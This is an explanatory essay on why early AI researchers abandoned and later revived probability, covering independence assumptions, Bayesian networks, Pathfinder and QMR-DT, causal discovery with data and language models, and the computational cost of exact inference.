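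If Charniak was right, dependence was a poor reason to prefer another method to probability, but it may still have been a common one. Charniak observed that PROSPECTOR's method and Pearl's early work had not influenced researchers in medical AI. He attributed this to the strong assumptions in that work that symptoms were independent and diseases mutually exclusive, which those researchers widely believed to be false.

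### Reasons instead of numbers

Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, objected to the numbers themselves. Specialists readily state a rule but hesitate to give it a numerical strength, and their answers vary with the day of the week, their mood and the preceding questions. Changing the numbers by less than 30% did not affect the performance of most systems. Doyle suspected that a number often stood in for more specific knowledge that the specialist had not yet put into words.

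One rule of the time recommended investments in high technology, with a strength of 0.8, for clients in the 50% income bracket who studied market trends carefully. Doyle would have kept the rule but replaced the 0.8 with a list of exceptions. Such rules have the form "A without B gives C", meaning that the program concludes C if it has concluded everything in A and nothing in B. The specialist adds exceptions after seeing the program make mistakes on test problems. Doyle expected this to take no more work in the end than using numbers, because builders of numerical systems also had to analyse such cases to improve performance.

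Doyle's approach appealed mainly because its conclusions were easier to explain. A numerical program could show how it had calculated a figure, but only in terms of other figures. Doyle's program would list the assumptions behind its conclusion, so a specialist who disagreed could see where an exception was missing.

This complaint does not involve independence, although exceptions can express a known dependence. In the second imaginary town, everyone with a fever and no cough is ill, so "fever without cough gives disease" is a good rule once the program has checked for a cough. But the specialist must already know about the dependence, and there may be as many exceptions as combinations of findings.

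Doyle also described a way to recover degrees of belief from the rules, but it too assumes independence. The program finds every set of conclusions that the rules permit and gives each a probability that halves with each additional statement. Suppose the rules allow either c1 or its negation and, separately, either c2 or its negation. There are four sets of equal size, each with a probability of 1/4, so c1 and c2 each have a probability of 1/2. The probability of both together is 1/4, the product of their individual probabilities. The same happens whenever no rule connects two groups of statements, because the sizes of the sets add and so their probabilities multiply.

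Doyle admitted that some probabilities come from measurement or long experience, and that breaking them down into cases might be impossible or impractical. His proposal had no complete way to combine these probabilities with reasons.

Cheeseman thought that such methods forced probabilistic reasoning into the form of logic. He would replace the default rule that all birds fly unless proved otherwise with the statement that *most* birds fly, which a program can weigh along with other evidence. He also objected that a method without numbers can pick out the most probable hypothesis but can't show when even that hypothesis is unlikely. He agreed, though, that a program should keep track of the evidence behind each probability.

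Henrion answered the demand for explanations with a ledger, an idea from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. The ledger lists the weight of each finding for or against a conclusion in a form that doctors can read easily. But a fixed weight for each finding is accurate only if the findings are conditionally independent, so on this point the demand for explanations was connected to the independence problem.

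### One number for two kinds of ignorance

Quinlan and others also complained that a single probability doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on. This objection applies even to one proposition, so it can't depend on how several propositions are related.

Cheeseman's reply uses a black box that puts out decimal digits. Before we see any, we should assign a probability of 0.1 to the next digit being a 7. After 10,000 digits, with each digit equally common and in no noticeable order, the probability is still 0.1, but we expect further evidence to change it less. Cheeseman expresses this expected change with a standard deviation, which is large at first and about 0.003 at the end. Someone who must bet immediately needs only the probability, while someone who could wait for more digits also needs the standard deviation.

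Saffiotti, in *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, describes a similar reply by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who treats the probability itself as an unknown quantity and spreads belief over its possible values. Saffiotti thought this answered the objections of philosophers better than those of people building AI systems, because it made both the representation and the computation much heavier.

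One of Saffiotti's examples against single numbers is really about dependence. His friend Giancarlo sells school books. Giancarlo is generally honest, so one might believe 80% of what he says, but he lies about his books. Giving every statement a probability of 80% treats his truthfulness as independent of the topic. Saffiotti acknowledges that a separate probability for each topic would correct this in principle, but asks where all the conditional probabilities would come from.

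### What participants and textbooks said later

Henrion, Breese and Horvitz worked on the return to probability, so they had a stake in this history. They write that enthusiasm for simple Bayes began to fade in the early 1970s, despite its successes in diagnosis. One possible reason they give is that many early programs had poor user interfaces and did not fit the way doctors worked. The "more often-cited" reason was that the assumptions of mutually exclusive diseases and conditionally independent findings were too restrictive. Critics also thought formal calculation did not match the informal, qualitative way people reason.

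Henrion and colleagues suggest that the arrival of rule-based systems was perhaps the decisive reason researchers turned away from probability. These systems could hold large amounts of expert knowledge in a form that seemed easy to extend, and many of the researchers who built them had little exposure to probability or interest in it. The rules restricted dependence about as severely as simple Bayes did, but less visibly, which helps explain how researchers could reject simple Bayes for its independence assumptions and adopt rules that also made such assumptions. Some researchers also wrongly believed that every Bayesian method had to assume that diseases were mutually exclusive and findings conditionally independent.

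Other accounts put more weight on the size of probability distributions. *The Bayesian Network Representation*, a chapter of Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's textbook on probabilistic models, explains that a full joint distribution is too large to store, compute with, obtain from a specialist, or estimate from data. It calls these problems "the main barrier to the adoption of probabilistic methods for expert systems". An article on Pearl in Communications of the ACM likewise attributes probability's fall from favour to the exponential complexity of distributions over many variables. *Computational Difficulties*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives four reasons why researchers abandoned the work of the 1960s, and false independence is not among them: the amount of calculation, McCarthy and Hayes's objection, people's poor estimates of probability, and the need for massive amounts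 of data.

Explanations that emphasize size are compatible with those that emphasize false assumptions, because the full table was too large and the standard way to shrink it was to assume independence, which few people in medicine believed. Evidence from Charniak in 1983 and Henrion and colleagues in 1991 indicates that this assumption was a leading objection, usually paired with the single-disease restriction. Objections to independence do not explain McCarthy and Hayes's doubts, Doyle's case for reasons, or the complaint that one number can't express ignorance, all of which would have stood even if every finding had been conditionally independent. None of these authors surveyed the researchers who turned away from probability, so there is no basis for saying that independence influenced more of them than the lack of numbers or the appeal of rules.

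## Did Bayesian networks remove the need to assume independence?

Simple Bayes makes the same independence assumption about every finding, whether or not anybody believes it. With a Bayesian network, the builder draws an arrow wherever one event may directly affect another, and assumes independence only where an arrow is missing. Pearl developed the method for AI in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986). Other researchers had independently invented similar graphs, and Heckerman cites examples from as early as 1921.

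### Arrows and small tables

The rule behind a Bayesian network starts from a fact about all probability distributions. Put the variables in any order. Then

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1).

This saves nothing by itself, because the last factor alone needs a probability for every combination of the other variables. The saving comes from deciding, for each variable, which of the earlier ones matter. These are its parents, and each has an arrow to it. If knowing the parents makes all the other earlier variables irrelevant, each factor shrinks to the probability of a variable given its parents:

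P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn).

The builder supplies one small table per variable. Pearl points out that the tables can't contradict one another, because any set of them multiplies out to a proper joint distribution. Other ways of stating probabilities are more prone to contradiction. For example, if someone gives a joint probability for every pair among three variables, usually no distribution fits all three probabilities.

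Heckerman's network for Mr Holmes's burglar alarm has six yes/no variables and five arrows. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow to the alarm, earthquake has one to the newscast, and the alarm has one to each neighbour's call. The tables are:

| Event | Given | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | – | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | – | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | neither burglary nor earthquake | 0.01 |
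| Alarm | earthquake only | 0.2 |
| Alarm | burglary only | 0.95 |
| Alarm | both | 0.96 |
| Newscast | no earthquake | 0.0002 |
| Newscast | earthquake | 0.9 |
| Watson calls | no alarm | 0.4 |
| Watson calls | alarm | 0.8 |
| Mrs Gibbons calls | no alarm | 0.04 |
| Mrs Gibbons calls | alarm | 0.4 |

These 12 numbers determine the whole joint distribution, which would otherwise need 2^6 − 1, or 63. For example, the probability of a burglary, an alarm and both calls, with no earthquake and no newscast, is 0.0001 × 0.9997 × 0.95 × 0.9998 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 3 in 100,000.

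Six variables form 15 pairs, so ten possible arrows are missing, and the independence assumptions they represent replace the other 51 numbers. A network with all 15 arrows would need all 63 numbers and no independence assumptions. Simple Bayes is also a Bayesian network, with an arrow from the disease to each finding and no others. Bayesian networks therefore don't require any particular independence assumption, but they need at least one to be smaller than the full table.

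### The newscast again

MYCIN's rules wrongly treated a newscast about an earthquake as evidence of a burglary. Heckerman's tables give these probabilities of a burglary, in chances per 10,000:

| What else Holmes knows | Without the newscast | With the newscast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Both neighbours called | 16 | 6 |
| The alarm sounded | 94 | 8 |
| The alarm did not sound | 0.05 | 0.05 |

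If Holmes has no evidence about the alarm, the newscast does not change the probability of a burglary. After the two calls, the newscast cuts it by almost two-thirds, because an earthquake would explain the alarm. If he heard the alarm himself, the newscast cuts it by more than nine-tenths. A burglary is improbable even after both calls, because burglaries are rare and this alarm often goes off for no reason.

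The builder described how the alarm responds to its two causes. The connection between newscasts and burglaries could then be calculated, so nobody had to write a rule for it.

### Reading independence from the graph

The arrows also show which variables are independent, before anyone supplies a number. Three variables in a row can be connected in three ways:

| Pattern | Example | If the middle variable is unknown | If it is known |
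|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | burglary → alarm → Watson's call | the ends are usually dependent | independent |
| Common cause | Watson's call ← alarm → Mrs Gibbons's call | usually dependent | independent |
| Common effect | burglary → alarm ← earthquake | independent | usually dependent |

Fever and cough in the first imaginary town have a common cause, while Charniak's dog in the yard is a common effect of the family's absence and the bowel trouble. The causes of a common effect also become dependent when somebody learns of one of the effect's consequences, so a call from Watson is enough to make burglary and earthquake dependent.

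For two variables further apart, Pearl's test checks every path between them. A chain or common cause blocks the path if its middle variable is known. A common effect blocks the path unless the effect itself, or something it leads to, is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given what is known.

The only path from the newscast to a burglary runs through the earthquake and the alarm. With no other information, the alarm blocks this path because it is a common effect of earthquakes and burglaries. Watson's call unblocks the path because it is evidence about the alarm. If a seismologist then tells Holmes for certain whether there was an earthquake, the path is blocked again, and the newscast no longer affects the probability of a burglary.

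These conclusions hold whatever numbers are in the tables. Pearl saw this as a practical advantage, because an expert's careless estimates cannot remove an independence that the expert has expressed in the graph. But if that independence is mistaken, adjusting the numbers cannot correct it.

### Passing messages without counting twice

Pearl also showed how to update beliefs by passing messages in both directions along the arrows. Researchers had worried that this would make beliefs reinforce each other endlessly. A stronger belief in a disease makes its symptoms more probable, and if the program then treated that increase as new evidence for the disease, belief in both could keep growing.

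Pearl's solution keeps the support from causes separate from the support from effects. In one of his examples, exactly one of three suspects is a murderer. There is an 80% chance that the murderer was the last person to hold the weapon, and a 10% chance for each of the other two suspects. A laboratory then examines the fingerprints, so the graph is a chain from murderer to last holder to laboratory report. The report gives likelihoods of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for the first, second and third suspect having been the last holder.

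Suppose that the other testimony gives the suspects probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% of being the killer. (These three figures are invented.) The message going up the chain is the likelihood of the report for each possible killer. For the first suspect it is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75,

and for the others it is 0.61 and 0.54. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities and scaling the results to add up to 1 raises the first suspect's probability of being the killer from 50% to 56%.

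The downward message gives the three suspects probabilities of 45%, 31% and 24% of having held the weapon last, based only on the other testimony. Multiplying these by the laboratory report's likelihoods and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives 54%, 28% and 18%. The downward message must leave out the laboratory report because using the updated 56% would count the report twice.

In a tree, passing messages between variables gives the exact probabilities in a time proportional to the length of the longest path. The method extends to any network with only one path between each pair of variables, such as the one for Holmes's alarm. In other networks, the same evidence can reach a variable by more than one path, and exact calculation can take much more computation.

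### Pathfinder with and without the assumption

The most direct test of whether networks improved diagnosis came from Pathfinder, a program to help pathologists identify lymph node diseases. Heckerman and colleagues began it in 1983, with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani as the expert. These diseases are hard to diagnose, and studies had found that non-specialists disagreed with the experts in as many as half of cases.

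An early version used a method inspired by Dempster and Shafer's theory. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman recalls secretly replacing it with simple Bayes while Nathwani was trying out cases. Nathwani soon asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" In a later formal comparison, simple Bayes did better than both the old method and one that multiplied likelihood ratios as PROSPECTOR did.

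But the findings were not conditionally independent. In certain diseases, for example, a lymph node that contains many follicles (round clusters of cells) is much more likely to have lost the channels between them. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) describes how he and Nathwani tried to draw a network that included such dependences and failed because there were too many diseases to consider at once. They succeeded after Heckerman broke the problem into small networks, each for telling apart two diseases that a pathologist might confuse. A program then combined these into one large network.

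Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared the last simple Bayes version with the network. Both versions assumed that the patient had exactly one disease, which was reasonable because two diseases rarely affect the same part of a lymph node. A pathologist who was not a leading specialist examined tissue from 53 patients and entered the same observations into both programs.

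| | Simple Bayes | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Features | 112 | 108 |
| Probabilities in the program | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert had to supply | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours to build | about 48 | about 85 |
| Expert's average rating, from 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Agreement with the expert's diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss to the patient, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

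The network contained more than four times as many probabilities, but Nathwani supplied fewer of them. For each feature, he grouped the diseases in which it was equally common and gave one set of figures for each group.

Nathwani rated the programs' answers without knowing which program produced each one. A difference in ratings this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The last row of the table also accounts for how serious each mistake would be. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, which Nathwani valued at $20. By this measure, the network was worth about $6,000 more per patient, and the extra 40 hours of work would pay for itself after three patients. The evidence for this benefit is weaker because it depends on a handful of cases where the programs chose the wrong diagnosis. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

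Heckerman and Nathwani judged the programs against Nathwani's own opinion, based on the list of observations, rather than against the patient's actual disease. The study therefore shows how closely each program reproduced the judgement of the expert who had supplied its numbers. They chose this standard because mistakes in examining the tissue would have hidden the difference between the programs. In a separate study that used the true diagnosis, such mistakes hid it completely.

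The two versions also differed in more than their independence assumptions. Heckerman looked for the causes in the 12 cases where the network's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points. Representing dependences had helped in eight of them, but the pathologist had observed findings that depended on each other in only three. In the other five, the network helped because its probabilities were easier for Nathwani to estimate. He had previously needed to average over several types of cell in his head to say how often a disease produces cells of a certain colour. With the network, he could give a figure for each type. In some cases, grouping the diseases or Nathwani's greater experience had also improved the numbers.

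One case involved a disease with two subtypes. One subtype always has dead tissue and sometimes has many plasma cells, a kind of immune cell. The other may have no dead tissue but never has many plasma cells. A patient with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore cannot have either subtype. The old program treated the subtypes as one disease with independent findings, so it wrongly kept the disease as a possible diagnosis. Splitting the disease in two made the findings independent within each subtype, much as Charniak's intermediate states did for lung symptoms.

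The results suggest that false independence assumptions did some harm in Pathfinder, but the old version, whose builders had already merged the most obviously dependent features, still agreed with the expert in 89% of cases. In the foreword to Heckerman's book, MYCIN's designer Edward Shortliffe writes that Heckerman's work convinced him that practical methods for using probability existed. He says researchers in the 1970s would not have used probability for a problem of this size, and he lists inaccurate independence assumptions first among four reasons they had abandoned it.

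### What a missing arrow still assumes

Pathfinder's network replaced one sweeping assumption with many specific ones, and someone had to judge each of them. Pearl thought people made such judgements easily, and Nathwani could judge the small comparisons between diseases. But Heckerman's method for combining them was not guaranteed to work when some probabilities were zero, so Nathwani spent more than eight hours checking independences in the combined network. He called the process "quite painful".

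Some of the network's independence assumptions were deliberate approximations. Six of its features each recorded the percentage of cells that were of a particular type. These percentages cannot be independent, because together they can't exceed 100%. Heckerman and Nathwani treated them as independent given the disease, then added a node that ruled out impossible totals.

The number of arrows also depends on the order in which the builder considers the variables. Pearl imagines several coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. With ten coins, a builder who starts with the coins needs ten arrows, one from each coin to the detector. A builder who starts with the detector needs all 55 possible arrows, because the coins become dependent once the state of the detector is known. Both graphs can represent the same probabilities, but the second doesn't show that the coins are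 independent of one another. Putting causes before effects usually gives the simpler graph, so the method works best when the builder already understands the causes.

Even in a Bayesian network, a variable with many parents needs a large table. If ten diseases can cause a finding, the table needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of diseases. A common shortcut, called a noisy OR, assumes that each disease's chance of producing the finding doesn't depend on which other diseases are present. The table can then be calculated from 11 numbers, one for each disease and one for the chance that the finding appears without any of them. In Heckerman's alarm example, the noisy OR uses the probabilities of an alarm given burglary alone, earthquake alone and neither to give a probability of 0.96 for both together, which matches his table. But the noisy OR is another independence assumption,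 and it would fail if one disease made another more likely to produce the finding.

### Different graphs that fit the same data

A builder who distrusts experts can try to learn the network's arrows from data. Some programs test for conditional independence and remove arrows where they find it. Others score whole graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for extra arrows. Both approaches have a limit that more data cannot remove.

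In the first imaginary town, for example, the natural graph has arrows from the disease to fever and to cough. But the town's table fits equally well if fever causes the disease and the disease causes cough, or if cough causes the disease and the disease causes fever. All three graphs imply that fever and cough are independent given the disease, and each can reproduce the table's eight cells from five numbers. Records of a million more patients therefore couldn't show which graph is right.

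The choice of graph makes no difference to diagnosis, because the three graphs give the same probabilities, but it matters to a doctor who wants to know whether lowering the fever would cure the disease. Data can sometimes show which way the arrows point when one of the possible graphs contains a common effect. If fever and cough each caused the disease and had no other connection, they would be independent in the town as a whole. The table shows that they are not, which rules out that arrangement.

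Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, gave a learning program 1,000 simulated records from a chain of 50 variables, for which 50 different graphs make the same independence claims. The program found the links but had to choose their directions at random. Another method did better on the chains by making an extra assumption about the shape of the random noise. The first program did better on randomly generated graphs, where few links had ambiguous directions.

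A missing arrow implies an independence. Learning a network from data also requires assuming the converse, that an independence in the data implies a missing arrow, and this can be false. Suppose X2 equals X1 plus noise, and X3 equals 2 × X1 − X2 plus separate noise. X2 directly lowers X3, but a higher X1 tends to raise both. If X1 and the noise in X2 have equal variance, these effects cancel and X2 and X3 are uncorrelated. If all the quantities also follow a bell curve, X2 and X3 are independent even though one directly affects the other. Most learning methods assume that no such cancellation occurs. Kugler and colleagues call this assumption untestable and argue that researchers have no agreed way to decide when to accept it.

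### How reliably can programs find the arrows?

Recent tests show that programs can recover much of a network, but not all of it. ALARM, a standard test network that describes the monitoring of intensive-care patients, has 37 variables and 46 arrows. In *CasualSynth* (2026), a widely used learning algorithm made 12 errors on ALARM with 1,000 records, counting both missing and spurious arrows, and nine with 10,000 records. The extra data could not correct errors that arose because the algorithm never conditioned on more than four variables at once.

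Language models are another source of arrows, since they are trained on much of what experts have written. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) compared three language models with three learning algorithms on 26 networks of 8 to 70 variables. They combined the answers within each group and then merged the two sets of results.

| | Learned from 10,000 records | Language models | Both merged |
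|---|---|---|---|
| True arrows found, in either direction | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Of those found, share pointing the right way | 77% | 96% | – |

The language models were good at choosing the direction of an arrow, which data often cannot settle. Merging the two sources gave a more accurate graph than the better of them alone in 22 of the 26 networks. But even the merged graphs missed almost a fifth of the true arrows, and a missing arrow usually means a false claim of independence. The language models also added wrong arrows, almost a third of which ran directly from an indirect cause to its effect. Such an arrow is less harmful than a missing one, because it adds numbers to a table without implying any independence.

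Kitson and Constantinou used small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may find more arrows. But the test was easier than real work because the data came from the reference networks, with no errors and no hidden causes. A language model that had seen the correct network wrote the descriptions of the variables, which could also have given hints about the arrows.

A language model may also reproduce a published network from memory instead of working it out. Kitson and Constantinou tried to prevent this by renaming the variables. The risk varies between networks. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a model reproduced a small, famous network for lung disease almost perfectly, but for a 27-variable network about property investment it got two variable names right and no arrows. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven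 Causal Discovery* (2026) found that models reproduced the variable names of a well-known protein network much better than those of five other test networks. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) concludes from similar tests that researchers need new networks that the models cannot have seen.

The test networks often rest on expert judgement. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) uses 14 networks, including Pathfinder's, which has 109 variables and 195 arrows. When researchers generate data from Pathfinder's network, every independence that Nathwani asserted holds exactly, including the ones he and Heckerman knew to be approximations. A program that recovers the arrows has therefore reproduced Nathwani's opinion, which may differ from how the findings occur in patients. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based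 Causal Discovery* describes a stricter test, which uses laboratory devices with a known causal structure and variables that a computer can set directly.

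## What does it cost to reason about thousands of events instead of a handful?

Reasoning with probabilities requires storing the numbers and computing an answer from them. A Bayesian network reduces storage by replacing the full table of 2^n − 1 numbers with a small table for each variable, but it doesn't always reduce the computation. For some networks that fit easily on a 1980s computer, computing an answer would take the fastest machine longer than the age of the universe.

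### Summing out one variable at a time

In a chain of four true/false variables, A → B → C → D, suppose A has a 10% probability of being true, and each later variable has an 80% probability if the one before it is true and 20% if it is false. To find the probability of D directly, a program would multiply four numbers for each of the eight combinations of A, B and C, then add the results. A chain of 1,000 variables would have more than 10^300 combinations.

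It is much quicker to work along the chain:

P(B) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

P(C) = 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.356

P(D) = 0.356 × 0.8 + 0.644 × 0.2 = 0.4136

Each line removes one variable by adding over its two values, which is called summing it out. The answer is the same as before. D's table doesn't include A or B, so the program can sum out both before it uses that table. A chain of 1,000 variables takes 999 of these lines, or about 2,000 multiplications.

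The method is fast here because each variable has few neighbours. When a program sums out a variable, its neighbours may become dependent on one another, so the program has to store the result as a table over all of them. In the chain, that table covers only one variable.

A network of 900 yes/no variables can be arranged in a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns, with arrows from each variable to the one on its right and the one below. No variable has more than two parents, so the whole network needs only 3,481 numbers. But to find the probability that the variable in the bottom right corner is "yes", a program that works down the grid must keep a table with an entry for every combination of values across a row, and 30 variables have more than a billion combinations. Working through the variables in any other order also requires a table of at least roughly this size.

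Treewidth measures this difficulty. The calculation first links any two variables that are parents of the same variable and ignores the directions of the arrows. It then removes the variables one at a time, each time linking all the neighbours of the removed variable to one another. The width of a removal order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, and the treewidth is the smallest width among all possible orders. It is 1 for a chain, 30 for the grid, and n − 1 for a graph in which all n variables are linked to one another.

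The order in which a program removes variables can matter a great deal. Simple Bayes with one disease and 50 findings has a treewidth of 1, because the program can remove the findings first. If it removed the disease first, it would need a table over all 50 findings, with about 10^15 entries.

For yes/no variables, exact calculation takes roughly the number of variables times 2^(treewidth + 1) steps. *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout and de Campos, therefore lists exact inference among the "easy" problems when the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, however many variables there are.

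### A network for internal medicine

The best-known large case is QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of INTERNIST-I, the general diagnostic program that scored diseases without using probabilities. QMR stands for Quick Medical Reference, INTERNIST-I's successor, and DT for "decision theoretic". Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, including Heckerman, Henrion, Horvitz and Cooper, described QMR-DT in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991). They wanted to find out whether probabilistic methods would work on a medical knowledge base that had taken more than 20 person-years to build.

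The network has two layers, with 534 diseases at the top, 4,040 findings at the bottom, and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. On average, a disease has arrows to 76 findings, and a finding has arrows from ten diseases. A patient can have any number of diseases.

INTERNIST-I had used a scale from 1 to 5 to record how often each disease produces each finding. Randolph Miller, one of its developers, helped the team convert these grades to probabilities of 2.5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 98.5%. The prior probabilities came mainly from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. They ranged from 2% for asthma, angina and diabetes to 0.002% for a rare hormonal disorder.

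Shwe and colleagues made three independence assumptions and gave medical examples in which each one fails.

The assumption that diseases are independent of one another is reasonable for a heart attack and an overactive parathyroid gland, but a patient with a narrowed aortic valve is much more likely than others to have heart failure.

They also assumed that findings are conditionally independent given the patient's diseases. As in the earlier programs, intermediate states and differences in severity can break this assumption. For example, an overactive parathyroid causes both muscle weakness and constipation by raising blood calcium, which the network leaves out. The network also records whether a patient has cirrhosis, but not how severe it is.

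The last assumption is that each disease causes a finding independently of the patient's other diseases. This fits diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) and cancer of the right colon, which cause bleeding through separate processes. It fits less well when two diseases both cause weakness by raising blood calcium.

Because the priors depended on the patient's age and sex, Shwe and colleagues also had to assume that age and sex are independent both among all patients and among patients with each disease. Adams had shown in 1976 how restrictive such a pair of assumptions is. Shwe and colleagues acknowledged that their two assumptions were inconsistent with each other, and used them as a first approximation.

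### The noisy-or rule

The assumption that causes act separately leads to the noisy-or rule, which the previous section introduced as a way to shrink large tables. Under this rule, a finding is absent only if every disease that could have caused it fails to do so. The team added a "leak", the chance that the finding appears for some reason outside the network. If the patient has diseases 1, 2 and so on, which produce the finding with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, then

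P(finding present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …

Suppose, using invented figures, that diverticulitis causes hidden blood in the stool in 50% of patients, cancer of the right colon causes it in 80%, and the leak, the probability that something else causes it, is 5%. In a patient with both diseases, the probability of no blood is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.095, so the probability of blood is 90.5%.

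Without a leak, a single finding would rule out every combination of diseases that couldn't cause it. The leak stands for laboratory errors, harmless causes, and diseases the network leaves out. The omitted diseases mattered because INTERNIST-I's developers thought that covering the important problems of internal medicine would take about 750 diseases, and the network has 534. The largest leak was 15%, for a fast heartbeat.

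The noisy-or rule solved the storage problem. With it, the network needs one number for each arrow, one leak for each finding and one prior for each disease, for a total of 45,314 before any adjustment for age and sex. Full tables for the findings would need more than four million numbers even if every finding had the same number of possible causes, and far more in practice because some findings have many more than others.

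### Why positive findings are expensive

Computation was still a problem, because a patient could have any subset of the 534 diseases, and a program that applied Bayes' theorem directly would have to consider all 2^534 subsets. Shwe and colleagues calculated that this would take more than 10^144 years on a machine performing 100 billion multiplications a second, over 30 times as fast as a leading supercomputer of the time. If each patient had exactly one disease, the program would only have to multiply the probabilities of the observed findings for each disease, which takes about 16,000 multiplications for 30 findings.

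Absent findings don't cause the difficulty. Suppose that two diseases have priors of 10% and 20% and produce a finding with probabilities of 80% and 50%, with no leak. For the finding to be absent, each disease must either be absent or fail to produce it, so

P(finding absent) = (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.828.

This calculation doesn't require listing the four combinations of diseases. With 534 diseases, it needs 534 factors instead of 2^534 terms. It works just as well for several absent findings at once, and the diseases remain independent of one another.

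If a finding is present, its possible causes become dependent, like the burglary and the earthquake once the alarm has sounded, and the calculation doesn't split into one factor per disease. Heckerman's quickscore algorithm gets round this by rewriting the presence of findings in terms of their absence. For two findings,

P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent).

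Every probability on the right side concerns only absent findings, so each is easy to calculate. But that side has four terms for two findings, eight for three, and 2^k for k.

On a Macintosh IIci, a desktop computer of the time, quickscore could handle a case with about nine positive findings in a minute. Each further finding doubles the work, so 20 findings would have taken about a day and a half, and 30 about four years.

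The difficulty of exact inference depends more on how the variables are connected than on how many there are. Shwe and colleagues contrast QMR-DT with MUNIN, a network for nerve disorders with over 1,000 variables and about 2,500 arrows. Exact methods could handle MUNIN because of how its arrows were arranged. QMR-DT had about 16 times as many arrows, and most of its findings shared possible causes with many other findings.

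### Sampling imaginary patients

Shwe and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities with a simulation method called likelihood weighting. In each trial, the program creates an imaginary patient by choosing at random which diseases are present. It gives this patient a weight equal to the probability that someone with those diseases would have the real patient's findings. After many trials, the program estimates the probability of a disease by dividing the total weight of the imaginary patients who have it by the total weight of all the imaginary patients.

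The program chose plausible diseases more often than their priors would dictate and adjusted the weights to compensate. Choosing by priors alone would have wasted most of its trials. The rarest disease, with a prior of 2 in 100,000, would have appeared less than once, on average, in 40,000 trials. To find plausible diseases, the program used a shortcut that combined simple Bayes with a procedure like INTERNIST-I's, much as Charniak had proposed, and accepted every disease whose probability exceeded 5% at any stage. This usually produced about 20 candidates. The program then ran 40,000 trials, revising the sampling probabilities as it went.

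The shortcut affects only how quickly the estimates settle. With enough trials, they approach the exact probabilities the network implies, but after a limited time they can still be far off. The team's estimates were close to quickscore's exact answers on small cases, and separate runs gave similar results on cases with 30 findings.

Shwe, Middleton and colleagues report a first test of QMR-DT's diagnoses in *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*. They used 23 cases that a medical publisher had written for training doctors, and recorded where each program ranked the correct disease:

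| Rank of the correct disease | QMR | QMR-DT |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 |

The difference was not statistically significant. The test was somewhat unfair to both programs. QMR's developers meant for doctors to use it interactively, but the team ran it once on each case. Every case had only one disease, so QMR-DT's ability to diagnose several at once gave it no advantage.

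In one case QMR ranked the correct diagnosis, a thyroid cancer, second, but QMR-DT ranked it 57th. The patient had a high level of a thyroid hormone, which this cancer doesn't normally cause. The publisher had intended the doctor to notice that the patient was taking oral contraceptives, which explained the high level. QMR-DT had no link between the two findings, so it ranked an inflammation of the thyroid that would account for the hormone higher than the cancer. QMR lacked the link too, but its scoring penalised unexplained findings less heavily.

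### Why no method is fast on every network

Even a cleverer exact method might not have made the simulation unnecessary. Cooper (1990), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, proved that no exact method can be fast on every network unless thousands of other hard problems also have fast solutions. A method is fast in this sense if its running time is bounded by some fixed power of the size of the problem.

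The proof turns a problem called 3-SAT into a question about a Bayesian network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. For example, one formula is

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z).

In the network, x, y and z each have a probability of 1/2 of being true. Each clause has its own variable, which has arrows from the three variables in the clause and is true exactly when the clause is true. A final variable is true exactly when all the clauses are. With many clauses, the network combines them two at a time to keep the probability tables small. The final variable has a probability above zero of being true if and only if the formula has a solution. So a program that could always calculate this probability quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

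3-SAT is NP-complete, as is checking whether a set of probabilities is consistent. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, which would prove that P = NP. Exact inference is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Shwe and colleagues note that this is true even of two-layer networks like QMR-DT's.

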